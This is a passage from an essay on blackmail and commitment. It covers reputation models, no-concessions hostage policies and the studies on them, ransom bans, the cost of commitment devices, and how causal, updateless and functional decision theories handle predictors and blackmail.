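The doubt can be much smaller than 10%. With the same payoffs for the blackmailers, Kreps and Wilson find that a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing a proud man is enough whenever more than ten encounters remain. They also show that this is essentially the only reasonable equilibrium, provided that nobody takes a refusal as evidence that the victim is less likely to be proud. Paul Milgrom pointed out to them that the blackmailers may all know the victim is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure that the others know it. Each then expects him to refuse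 in order to impress the rest.

In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer needs to be about 99.9% sure of payment, so a much smaller doubt is enough to deter her. If even 1% of victims are proud and she can't tell which, she leaves every victim alone, even when she is the last person who could threaten him. Ordinary victims are then protected without having to do anything. But if proud victims are so rare that the doubt isn't enough by itself, an ordinary man has to be willing to imitate them, and the thousand demands matter in this case. Kreps and Wilson say their result keeps the same basic structure when fighting costs more than deterring one rival is worth, but more encounters must then remain for fighting to be worthwhile.

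A single blackmailer who returns repeatedly can build a reputation too. When Kreps and Wilson make each side unsure whether the other is tough, the game resembles Chicken. Both may keep taking losses in the hope that the other will give in first, even if it was almost certain at the start that neither was really tough.

Every version of the model assumes that later players can see what earlier ones did. That assumption is doubtful for blackmail, where exposure is public but payment is usually secret. A victim who can pay secretly keeps his reputation for refusing even if he pays, so protecting that reputation gives him less reason to refuse. A blackmailer who understands this won't be much deterred by the reputation.

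### Governments that vow never to pay

Governments seem better placed than private victims to build a reputation, because they face hostage-takers repeatedly and the world watches how they respond. The United States and the United Kingdom both have a declared policy of making no concessions to terrorists who take hostages. Chatham House's *We do not negotiate with terrorists* (2022) gives the usual argument that if nations all refuse to pay, terrorists will stop seeing hostage-taking as a way to raise money or win concessions. Some experienced negotiators disagree and think refusing to engage leads to deaths.

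The American policy began almost by accident, as President Nixon's answer to a journalist's question. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, describes how the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum in March 1973 and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When the journalist asked about this, Nixon replied that the government would not give in to "blackmail demands". Hours later the terrorists killed two Americans and a Belgian. According to Jenkins, the policy originally aimed to stop the countries where kidnappings happened from leaving the problem to Washington, and deterrence became the main justification later.

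Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* when a government would want to commit in advance to refusing negotiation. Sandler and Arce (2003) summarize the model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that an attempt to capture hostages fails. The terrorists estimate that chance and the chance that the government will give in, and they attack if they expect to gain. The possible outcomes are no attack, a failed attack, a capture followed by concessions, and a capture followed by refusal.

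The terrorists' choice can be written as an inequality. Let *s* be the chance that they capture hostages and *g* the chance that the government then gives in. Let *M* be what a concession is worth to them, *N* what they get from holding hostages and being refused, and *K* what a failed attack costs them. They attack if

*s* × (*g* × *M* + (1 − *g*) × *N*) > (1 − *s*) × *K*.

If the terrorists believe the vow completely, *g* is zero and only *N* is left inside the bracket. A group that wants only ransom gains nothing from being refused, so it doesn't attack. A group that wants publicity may still find the attack worthwhile. Suppose it loses 4 if the attack fails, gains 5 in publicity if its demand is refused, and has an even chance of capturing hostages. Its expected gain of 2.5 exceeds its expected loss of 2, so it attacks even though it is certain the government will refuse. Security that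 cut its chance of success to 30% would stop it, because its expected gain would fall to 1.5 and its expected loss would rise to 2.8. If the group also welcomes martyrdom, so that even failure is worth something to it, neither the vow nor the security deters it.

Lapan and Sandler conclude that the vow works only under demanding conditions. In Sandler and Arce's summary, the terrorists must believe the vow and gain only from concessions, everyone must have all the relevant information, and the government must spend enough on security to prevent successful captures. The inequality suggests that security and the terrorists' motives can partly substitute for each other. If a group cares only about ransom and is certain it won't get any, the vow stops it even where security is poor.

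Credibility is the hardest condition for a government to meet. When it vows to refuse, it doesn't know whom the terrorists will capture, so it doesn't know how much it will lose by refusing. Concern for its reputation may be enough to make it refuse when the hostages matter less to it politically, but if the terrorists capture someone important enough, it will prefer to give in. Economists call such a plan time inconsistent. The same problem arises when someone sets a penalty for paying before knowing the worst harm that anyone could threaten. Terrorists who understand this problem have a reason to capture important hostages.

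Even firm advocates of the vow have broken it. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. Sandler and Arce say that only a restraint on the government, such as a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in, would make it unable to break its word.

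### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

The best statistical case for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They studied how often terrorists kidnapped nationals of three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. They modelled kidnappings as events that arrive at some average rate, estimated when that rate changed, and examined how terrorists' success in winning concessions affected later kidnappings. For 2001 to 2013, they found that such successes encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. For 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%.

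Jenkins reports how often hostage-takers won concessions in the cases they studied.

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, hostage-takers won concessions more often in American cases than in cases involving countries with a reputation for paying. Jenkins points out that some of those concessions may have come from other governments, and some from Washington in secret. After 2001, the American and British rate was about half that of the ten payers, so the study compares lower rates of concession with higher ones and can't show what would happen if a government never gave in. Eight of the ten payers belong to the EU, so the second and third groups also overlap heavily, and their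 results aren't independent confirmations.

Two other studies reached the opposite conclusion about who gets kidnapped. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Held Hostage* (2015), found little sign that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality. The media often accuse France of paying ransoms, but there was no discernible increase in kidnappings of French citizens. Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman of the think tank New America examined the cases of 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016 and, Jenkins reports, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

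Both studies did find a difference in what happened to hostages after capture. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. Mellon and his colleagues found that eight in ten hostages from the EU went free, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons.

If these two studies are right, the vow does nothing to reduce threats and makes each one more harmful. If Brandt and his colleagues are right, refusers face fewer threats, but the reduction is far smaller than refusal in Mechanical Blackmail would require. An 87% increase for payers means that a refuser faces about 53% as many threats as a payer. By the inequality for imperfect prediction, refusing is then worthwhile only if a concession costs more than about 53% of what refusal costs. In Mechanical Blackmail, a concession costs only 0.1% of what refusal costs.

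If we count only hostage deaths, and take both the 87% and the difference in killings at face value, a government that refuses concessions would have 47 deaths in every 100 kidnappings. If it made concessions, it would have 187 kidnappings but only about 22 deaths. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of cases and the policy probably explains only part of the difference in killings. Jenkins thinks the jihadists' hostility to the United States was a major factor. The comparison also leaves out the people terrorists kill using the ransom money, and Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of assault rifles it would buy. Still, the deterrent effect that Brandt and his colleagues found isn't large enough to settle the policy question by itself.

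Nobody can count the kidnappings that a vow prevented, which limits all these studies. If a government's refusal were perfectly predictable and hostage-takers cared only about concessions, its citizens would never appear in the data. The cases that do appear come disproportionately from kidnappers whom the vow failed to deter. They can show the harm refusal does when deterrence fails, but not how often deterrence succeeds.

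Comparing countries is one way around this, but a fair comparison is hard. Jenkins counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, against 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest vows of refusal, have the highest counts. But there may be more Americans in dangerous places, and terrorists have other reasons to target them. The numbers are also small, averaging about eight Americans a year. Comparing periods is no easier. There were 78 kidnappings in the 1970s, when the policy began, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s.

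Many of the kidnappers also weren't making the kind of prediction the theory assumes. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, were responsible for 18 of the 356 American cases, and Jenkins doubts that they understood US policy. Another 118 cases had unknown perpetrators, most of whom seem to have been criminals who wanted cash and didn't care whether it came from the government or a family. Others took whoever they happened to come across, and some criminal gangs sold their captives to terrorists. Such cases are weak evidence about how a careful blackmailer would respond to a victim she knew would refuse.

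Secret payments cause a different problem, because researchers may record them as refusals while the kidnappers know they were paid. This would tend to hide a real difference between payers and refusers. European governments have denied paying ransoms that newspapers say they paid. When the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis was released in Syria in 2014 after Qatar had negotiated with his captors, everyone involved denied that there had been a ransom, but the public speculated about one anyway. Secret payments also make honest refusals less convincing. Jenkins notes that some terrorists have believed that rescues and escapes were disguised deals.

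### When somebody else can pay

The American vow covers only the government. Families and companies have always been able to negotiate, and other governments have made concessions for American hostages, sometimes with Washington's encouragement. A kidnapper who is certain that the US government won't pay may therefore still expect money.

In Argentina in the early 1970s, the government took a hard line, so urban guerrillas turned from kidnapping officials to kidnapping corporate executives. Companies paid, and the demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could bring in more than $1 million. The Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in neighbouring Uruguay, had to rob about 30 banks to get that much. Jenkins says the Argentine government's policy may have diverted kidnappings instead of deterring them.

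Brazil shows how concessions can invite more demands. In September 1969 its government released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. It released 40 for the German ambassador the following June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador after his abduction that December. Uruguay refused concessions but also had more kidnappings, many of them for publicity. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in all three countries, and Jenkins thinks the main reason was that the authorities had destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally. He considers capturing and punishing kidnappers more important than any policy on ransom.

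A government can forbid everyone to pay ransoms. Instead of relying on a vow not to pay, it can punish payment or freeze the family's money to remove their means to pay. Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransoms for a time, and Jenkins reports that the bans had little apparent effect. He thinks a ban may lead people to negotiate in secret, and that many would find it repugnant to prosecute a family for trying to save a relative.

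The US government's reluctance to prosecute families who pay ransoms weakens the threat of prosecution. At least two American families with relatives held by Islamic State were warned that they could be prosecuted if they tried to pay. Justice Department officials have since said that they never contemplated prosecuting such families, and in 2015 President Obama publicly confirmed that the government would not. A kidnapper who knows this has little reason to think that the threat will stop a family from paying.

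Some lawmakers have responded to ransomware, software that locks an organization's files until it pays, with payment bans that cover a narrower group of victims. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 barred state agencies and local governments from paying, and in 2025 the British government proposed a similar ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Officials may be easier to hold to a ban than desperate parents, since they are spending public money and must account for it. But a ban can deter only attackers who check whom they are attacking. Those who send malicious software to thousands of addresses will still hit some public bodies by accident, and those who choose their targets can turn to private companies, as the guerrillas did in Argentina.

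## What a commitment costs and when it comes too late

Someone who expects to meet one blackmailer at most has no use for a reputation, so he may consider buying a commitment device instead. If she threatens every payer, an agent without a device pays her and loses *r*. An agent with a device loses its price, *c*, and also loses *e* × *L* on average from mistaken threats. The device is therefore worth buying only if

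*c* < *r* − *e* × *L*.

In Mechanical Blackmail, that means he should spend at most $1,000 on the device if the blackmailer never makes a mistake. If *e* is 0.09%, mistaken threats cost him $900 on average, so the device is worth at most $100.

A commitment device is worth at most the amount the blackmailer demands. A man threatened with a $1,000,000 loss unless he pays $1,000 would pay if he had no device, so the device can save him at most $1,000.

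He also has to buy the device before he knows whether he will need it. Let *p* be the chance that he ever meets such a blackmailer. Then the condition becomes

*c* < *p* × (*r* − *e* × *L*).

| Chance of meeting the blackmailer | No mistaken threats | *e* = 0.05% | *e* = 0.09% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $1,000 | $500 | $100 |
| 5% | $50 | $25 | $5 |
| 0.1% | $1 | $0.50 | $0.10 |

At an error rate of 0.1% or more, the device isn't worth having even for free. A larger demand justifies spending more on it. With a demand of $100 million, as in Soares and Fallenstein's version, a chance of one in a thousand would justify spending $100,000 if the researcher made no mistakes.

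### What the agent has to pay for

The agent has to spend resources on the commitment device and its enforcement, on proving that it exists, on planning, and on extra devices if one doesn't cover every threat. He spends these even if nobody ever threatens him. If something goes wrong, he may also need the freedom he gave up, or suffer the threatened harm after someone threatens him by mistake.

A trustee might charge $40 to hold the agent's money and keep it from blackmailers. Enforcing this arrangement is harder, because the agent will later want to break it. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives an example from Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor arrives, an agent who follows CDT might pay $100 for an armed assistant who will shoot him if he takes both boxes. After the prediction, he would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even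 if he believes the predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty. A blackmail victim can sensibly spend no more than $1,000 on a commitment device, but the device has to hold even when he would pay almost $999,000 to escape it.

To prove the commitment, the agent might pay a notary $30 to certify the contract and file a copy where a blackmailer will find it. This can be worth the fee, since even small errors in what the blackmailer sees can undermine a commitment. Lowering the rate of mistaken threats from 0.09% to 0.08% saves the agent $100 on average if he is certain to meet a blackmailer, but only $5 if the chance is 5%. A public contract against blackmail also suggests that its owner has something to hide.

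Yudkowsky and Soares object to commitments partly because they take foresight and planning. An agent who spends an afternoon with a lawyer, working out who might threaten him and how, could easily owe $200, which is four times what the device is worth when the chance of blackmail is 5%. If he doesn't think of blackmail until the letter comes, he has no commitment in place and pays the $1,000.

A device that blocks one kind of concession may leave others open. The trustee who controls the agent's money can't stop him from giving the blackmailer a password or hiring her nephew. Suppose he might face any of 20 kinds of demand, each with a 0.5% chance and each as bad for him as paying $1,000. If the blackmailers make no mistakes, a separate device for each kind is worth at most $5, so he won't buy any of them at $10 apiece. A single device covering all 20 would be worth $100.

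But a broad device is more likely to block something he wants to do. Suppose it stops every payment demanded under threat, and a builder whose bill he forgot threatens to sue him for $1,000. He owes the money and wants to pay, but he can't, and the lawsuit costs him another $3,000. A 1% chance of something like this adds $30 to the device's average cost.

The formula already includes the harm from a mistaken threat as *e* × *L*, and the agent can reduce that harm by committing to only a small chance of refusal. With the device that blocks payment one time in a thousand, a threat costs him $1,999 on average, which replaces *L*. The device is then worth about $998 instead of $100, provided it deters the blackmailer.

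### Paying to avoid a later choice

An agent who can't bind himself may instead pay to avoid the choice. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case in which a CDT agent does this, although he could have kept his money by doing nothing.

They start with a simpler problem, the Adversarial Offer. A seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing the $3, and he loses $0.25 on average, so an agent who follows EDT buys nothing.

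An agent who follows CDT buys a box. He treats the contents as fixed, and he knows that at least one box is full, because the seller can't have expected him to buy both. His probabilities for the two boxes being full therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. He expects that box to contain at least $1.50 on average, so buying it for $1 seems to gain him at least $0.50. Once he has bought it, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

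The seller can be much less accurate than the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail. If she is right only 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least a cent, and the seller makes about a cent on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will not make the offer if he pays her $0.20. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, and on Monday he expects, as an outsider would, that the purchase will lose him $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he would have lost nothing by turning down both offers.

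The buyer would still pay on Monday if he followed EDT that day but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday. He is protecting himself from his own later choice, as the agent in Newcomb's problem does when he hires the armed assistant.

Defenders of CDT explain the agent's change of mind in Newcomb's problem by noting that he can influence what goes into the box only before the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so the buyer's influence over it doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday. He changes his mind only because he treats his present choice differently from his future ones. They add that philosophers need to be careful when judging a theory by a series of choices, and that the single choice in the Adversarial Offer already costs the buyer money on average.

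A defender of CDT might also suggest that the buyer toss a coin. If the seller can't predict the toss, each box is full half the time and the buyer makes money. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that CDT never gives him a reason to toss a coin instead of buying the box he thinks is more likely to be full. The seller could also empty both boxes whenever she sees him toss a coin.

They assume that the buyer can't commit himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. If he could, he would avoid the certain loss of $0.20, but he wouldn't commit to buying nothing. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday he regards the contents of the boxes as fixed, and he would commit to buying whichever box seemed more likely to be full. He would want to commit to buying nothing only if he had the chance before Sunday.

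### When the prediction rests on old information

Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that a person who can bind himself before the prediction to taking one box should do so. He means that the person should turn his later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision.

In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, the chance to commit comes later than in their earlier version. In both, a researcher who expects an AI system to pay can demand $100 million to stop a virus that would otherwise cost each of them $150 million. In Retro Blackmail, after the researcher gets the system's original source code but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system has a chance to modify itself so that it would refuse to pay. The system knows all this, and the researcher takes that chance into account when he predicts whether it will pay.

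Although the researcher hasn't released the virus yet, a system that follows CDT turns down the chance to commit itself. A system that would take the chance would be better off, because the researcher could work this out from its original code and would leave it alone. But the CDT system reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on what a copy of its original code would do, and that nothing it does now can affect the copy. It therefore considers four possibilities.

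| | The copy commits to refusing | The copy doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|
| The system commits to refusing | No virus, no loss | Virus released, loses $150 million |
| The system doesn't commit | No virus, no loss | Virus released, pays $100 million |

If the copy commits, the system is safe whatever the system does. If the copy doesn't commit, the virus is coming, and the system is better off able to pay. Committing therefore never helps the system and may cost it $50 million, so it wouldn't commit even if committing were free.

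If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the copy won't commit, committing would cost it $25 million on average, so it would even pay any smaller sum to avoid committing. Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent could, without contradiction, be certain that the copy won't commit, and that it would then be willing to pay $49 million.

They object that two of the four possibilities can't happen. The copy runs the same code and faces the same choice, so it commits if and only if the system does. That leaves "both commit", which costs nothing, and "neither commits", which costs $100 million. They want a decision theory under which the system can reason that the copy will make the same decision it does.

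Committing before the theft doesn't help the system either if the stolen code predates the commitment. Suppose the system can commit on Monday, and on Tuesday the researcher steals an archived copy of its original code. Committing on Monday wouldn't change the archive, so under CDT the system still has no reason to commit.

A human victim could be in a similar position. Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail judges him entirely by a psychological profile from last year, and can predict from it which contracts he will sign this year. If he follows CDT, he thinks that signing one now can't affect what she does. If she is going to threaten him, signing will only turn a loss of $1,000 into a loss of $1,000,000. But if she will also check whether he has signed a contract, signing does affect her decision, and CDT recommends it if the contract doesn't cost too much. Old information therefore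 causes trouble only when the blackmailer relies on it alone.

### Son-of-CDT

An agent that follows CDT and can rewrite its own decision procedure has a reason to do so if it expects to meet predictors. Writers on the subject call the new procedure Son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky describes it by imagining an agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. This agent wants its later self to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor scans its brain after 7am, and both boxes if the predictor scanned it before 7am.

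A predictor that scans the agent at 6am may know as much as one that scans it after 7am, because a good predictor can foresee how the agent will rewrite itself at 7am, and so what it will do at 9am. The agent treats the two scans differently because at 7am it believes it can affect the later one but not the earlier one. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the new agent as treating the moment when its code was written as having magical significance. Any further agents it builds treat that same moment as special.

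Suppose two blackmailers decide at 9am whether to run the program in Mechanical Blackmail. One studied the agent at 8am and the other has only a scan from 6am, but both predict its behavior perfectly. The agent refuses to pay anyone who relies on the 8am study, so the first blackmailer doesn't run the program. It pays anyone who relies on the 6am scan, so the second runs the program and collects $1,000.

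At 7am, the agent regards whatever depends on the 6am scan as beyond its control. It believes that any threat based on that scan will come whatever it does now, and that the exception for early scans will then save it $999,000. This gives it a reason to write the exception, even though an agent that refused everybody would lose nothing to either blackmailer. The system in Retro Blackmail has the same reason to turn down the commitment.

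Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT because they think a correct theory of rational choice should recommend its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that an agent should change its methods for future problems but not for ones already under way. These philosophers regard this inconsistency over time as rational.

### Whether one early commitment is enough

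A defender of CDT can reply that Retro Blackmail is rare, and that an agent who commits today to refusing all blackmail will be protected against nearly everyone who might threaten him later. A reader called Dweomite suggests something similar in a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), an essay that argues against CDT. Dweomite imagines two firm believers in CDT who discuss Newcomb's problem and commit to taking one box in case they ever face it. They realize that they are unlikely to meet that exact problem, so they look for a commitment that covers the whole class of such problems. After some mathematics, they arrive at something close to functional decision theory without ever doubting CDT.

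An agent who committed to refusing all blackmail wouldn't have to foresee each situation or buy a device for each kind of threat. But he would have to define blackmail well enough to distinguish it from a lawsuit or hard bargaining. One of Dweomite's characters worries that blackmail is hard to define, and that she may not be able to keep a commitment she doesn't understand precisely.

The commitment also has to be binding. Dweomite's characters assume that the predictor can read their decision procedure, so they can commit just by deciding to. That might work for a program that can rewrite its code and then lock it. But Oesterheld and Conitzer think humans certainly can't commit themselves to whatever they like, so a person would still need a commitment device.

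Another commenter, dxu, replies that the two characters would end up with Son-of-CDT. They would still take both boxes if the predictor had studied them before their conversation, even if she could foresee how it would end. Vladimir Nesov adds that rewriting oneself in this way stops further losses but doesn't reverse past ones. So the longer an agent waits to commit, the more information about him his commitment won't cover.

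How much this matters depends on the share of blackmailers, *h*, who rely only on old information. Suppose that all the others predict the agent perfectly and can see his commitment. Suppose also that the agent follows CDT and thinks those with old information will threaten him whatever he does now. If he makes no commitment, he loses *r* to every blackmailer. If he commits to refusing everyone, he expects to lose *h* × *L* per blackmailer. If he commits to refusing everyone except those with old information, he expects to lose *h* × *r* per blackmailer.

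When *h* is 1% in Mechanical Blackmail, he loses an average of $1,000 without a commitment, $10,000 with a commitment to refuse everyone, and $10 with the exception. By his own reckoning, committing to refuse everyone is better than having no commitment only if *h* is below *r* / *L*, or 0.1%. The threshold is the same for mistaken threats because he treats a threat based on old information as one his refusal can't prevent. If those blackmailers could in fact foresee his commitment from their old information, committing to refuse everyone would deter them too and he would lose nothing, but he can't count that as a benefit under CDT.

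The reply is therefore largely right about the money for a person who can find a commitment device that is general enough and holds. Old letters and profiles are poor evidence of what somebody will do years later, and a careful blackmailer who stands to lose $1,000,000 would want more recent evidence. If only 1% of blackmailers rely on old information, they cost him 1% of what the commitment could have saved.

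The reply is much weaker for a program. Anyone who has its original code can run it and see exactly how the program would respond, so *h* could be close to 100%. The program also can't solve the problem by committing sooner, because under CDT nothing it does can affect a prediction based on its original code. Its designer can solve the problem by writing the original code to refuse.

An agent who cannot bind himself could still ask what he would have committed to if he could, and then do that. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that works this way and find that its choice depends on when the imaginary commitment takes place. Suppose it takes place just before the agent's first decision in the problem. On Thursday he decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans his brain, and on Saturday he faces Newcomb's problem. Before Thursday's decision, he would have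 committed to taking one box, so on Saturday he takes one. If nobody offers him a peppermint, his first decision comes on Saturday, after the scan, and he takes both boxes.

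## Choosing a policy instead of an act

If an agent asks what he would have committed to, the answer depends on when he imagines making the commitment. Several theories leave out the imaginary commitment and have the agent compare policies directly. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. In Mechanical Blackmail, the agent has a choice to make only if the letter comes, so his two policies are to pay if it comes or to refuse if it comes. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, the first policy costs him $1,000 and the second costs him nothing, so he picks the second. If a letter did arrive, he would follow his policy and refuse.

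Soares and Fallenstein use the term "policy selection" for choosing a policy instead of an act. The usual procedure is to take one's observations as given and then pick the best act. They point out that an agent who selects policies can always imitate this procedure, because following it is itself a policy, while the reverse isn't always possible. Selecting policies is better on average, as judged before anything has happened.

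Pruss objected that an agent who simply adopts a policy of refusing does better to drop it once the threat arrives, and that a good predictor knows he will. Anyone defending a theory that relies on policies therefore has to claim both that refusing is a good policy to adopt and that following it is still the right choice after the threat arrives.

### Plans, dispositions and programs

Edward McClennen defended a claim of this kind in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His resolute chooser picks the best plan at the outset and follows it, even at points where he would choose differently if he were starting afresh. McClennen contrasts him with a sophisticated chooser, who predicts his own later choices and makes only plans he expects to keep. A sophisticated victim of blackmail foresees that he would pay, so he never plans to refuse.

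A resolute chooser must have made his plan earlier, so someone who had never thought about blackmail before the letter came has no plan to stick to. Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory doesn't require one. Under this theory, an agent chooses the act that the most successful disposition would produce, whether or not he ever adopted that disposition. The victim asks whether people disposed to refuse in his position do better than people disposed to pay, and refuses if they do.

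In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Christopher Meacham considers another rule, which he calls cohesive expected utility theory. Under this rule, the agent does what it would have been best to commit himself to at the very beginning, judged by the beliefs he held before he had any evidence.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz groups Fisher's theory, Meacham's and functional decision theory (FDT) together. He distinguishes them from binding because in these theories the later self still makes a decision, by considering how agents with different dispositions fare. The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests the description "cooperating with your past self", which its author thinks makes the recommendations less counterintuitive.

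In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2009) imagines an AI system with source code *S* that receives an input *X* and has to return an output. The system considers what would follow if *S* returned one output on *X* instead of another. Every program that runs *S*, or logically equivalent code, on *X* will get the same output. Dai treats the physical world as another program that contains *S*.

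On this view, Mechanical Blackmail is a short program that can run *S* twice. The blackmailer first runs *S* on the input "letter" to predict the agent's response. If the result is "pay", she sends the letter, and the agent runs *S* on "letter" again. If the result is "refuse", the program stops. The agent picks the output that leads to the best outcome of the whole program, which is "refuse".

Dai's agent never uses its input to rule out the situations in which it would have seen something else. Ruling them out is the usual way of updating, so the theory later became known as updateless decision theory. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as estimated from its prior beliefs.

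In the 2009 version, the agent still chose one output for the one input it received. Dai changed this in 2010 so that the agent chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. To see why this can matter, suppose two copies of an agent see different numbers, 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they give different answers, A and B. Each copy knows that its answer should differ from the other's, but choosing an answer for its own number doesn't tell it which answer the other will give. The copies win if they both choose the same mapping, "A for 1, B for 2".

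McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a formula. For each possible mapping *f*, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where *E* runs over the ways the world might go, *U*(*E*) is how good each one is, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is how likely the agent thinks it is if he implements *f*. He finds the mapping with the highest total, and only then looks at his input and does what the mapping prescribes. When there is a single blackmailer and a single letter, choosing the output for "letter" and choosing the whole mapping come to the same thing.

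Choosing policies isn't enough by itself. Soares and Fallenstein, who trace the idea to David Gauthier's work in the 1990s, note that a version of CDT that selects policies would refuse in their original virus problem. But a system that followed it would still pay in Retro Blackmail, because it would continue to believe that its policy can't affect what a copy of its original code does. To refuse there, it needs a different view of what depends on its choice. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently finding such a view, which is the central idea of FDT.

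### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. They may be different makes, but both work properly, and somebody has asked each for 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, but not certain, because a cosmic ray might have hit the circuits. Neither calculator influences the other, and they agree because they are computing the same function.

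Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. The systems don't need a shared history. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still give the same sums.

Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the calculator there shows. If it had shown something else, she would have written something else, so what she writes depends on the display causally and subjunctively. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Now suppose the calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. Their colours are correlated but not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

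A blackmailer who predicts an agent by working out how he would reason about her letter is like the second calculator. If his reasoning leads to refusal, so does an accurate model of it, even though she finished the calculation first. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which develops FDT for different problems, allows that a predictor could even have made her prediction before the agent was born.

An FDT agent has no reason to treat early scans as an exception, as Son-of-CDT does. If a scan lets a blackmailer work out what the agent will do, her prediction depends on his decision function, whether the scan was early or later.

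How the blackmailer makes her prediction matters. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who follows FDT and knows this takes both boxes too, because the prediction would have been the same whatever he decided. Similarly, if a blackmailer threatens everyone who drives an expensive car because such people usually pay, her decision to threaten a driver doesn't depend on how he reasons. He should pay her, at least if she is the only blackmailer he will ever meet.

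### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in nearly the same form. Let *P* be the agent's probabilities and *G* a diagram of what depends on what. As before, *V* is the value of the outcome, *x* is what he has observed, and "do" means setting something by hand. An agent who follows CDT chooses the act *a* that maximizes

E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*).

An agent who follows FDT chooses the *a* that maximizes

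E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

Under CDT, the agent sets his physical act, and the arrows in *G* represent only causation, so a prediction of his choice stays the same whichever act he considers. Under FDT, he sets the output of his decision procedure, and *G* also has arrows from that output to everything that computes or accurately models it. The prediction therefore changes with the output he considers.

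The two formulas also use the observation differently. In CDT's formula, Obs = *x* is a fact that holds in every situation the agent considers, so if he has the letter, he has it in all of them. In FDT's formula, *x* only determines which output he sets. If he has the letter, he sets the output for "letter", and he can still suppose that no letter would have come if that output were different.

FDT appears inside its own definition, which makes the formula look circular. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the inner FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) names a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for the answer he is still working out. He can use the name without knowing the answer, as an accountant can write "total" at the foot of a column before adding it up. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to construct programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, so the self-reference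 is harmless.

The formula chooses an act for the observation received, as Dai's first version does. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy and then applies it, but they use the simpler form because it is easier to explain. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

### Running it on Mechanical Blackmail

The agent's diagram for Mechanical Blackmail starts with two outputs of his decision procedure, one for "letter" and one for "no letter". The blackmailer's prediction depends on the output for "letter". Her prediction determines whether she runs the program, and that determines which output controls what he does. His loss depends on whether the program is running and whether he pays.

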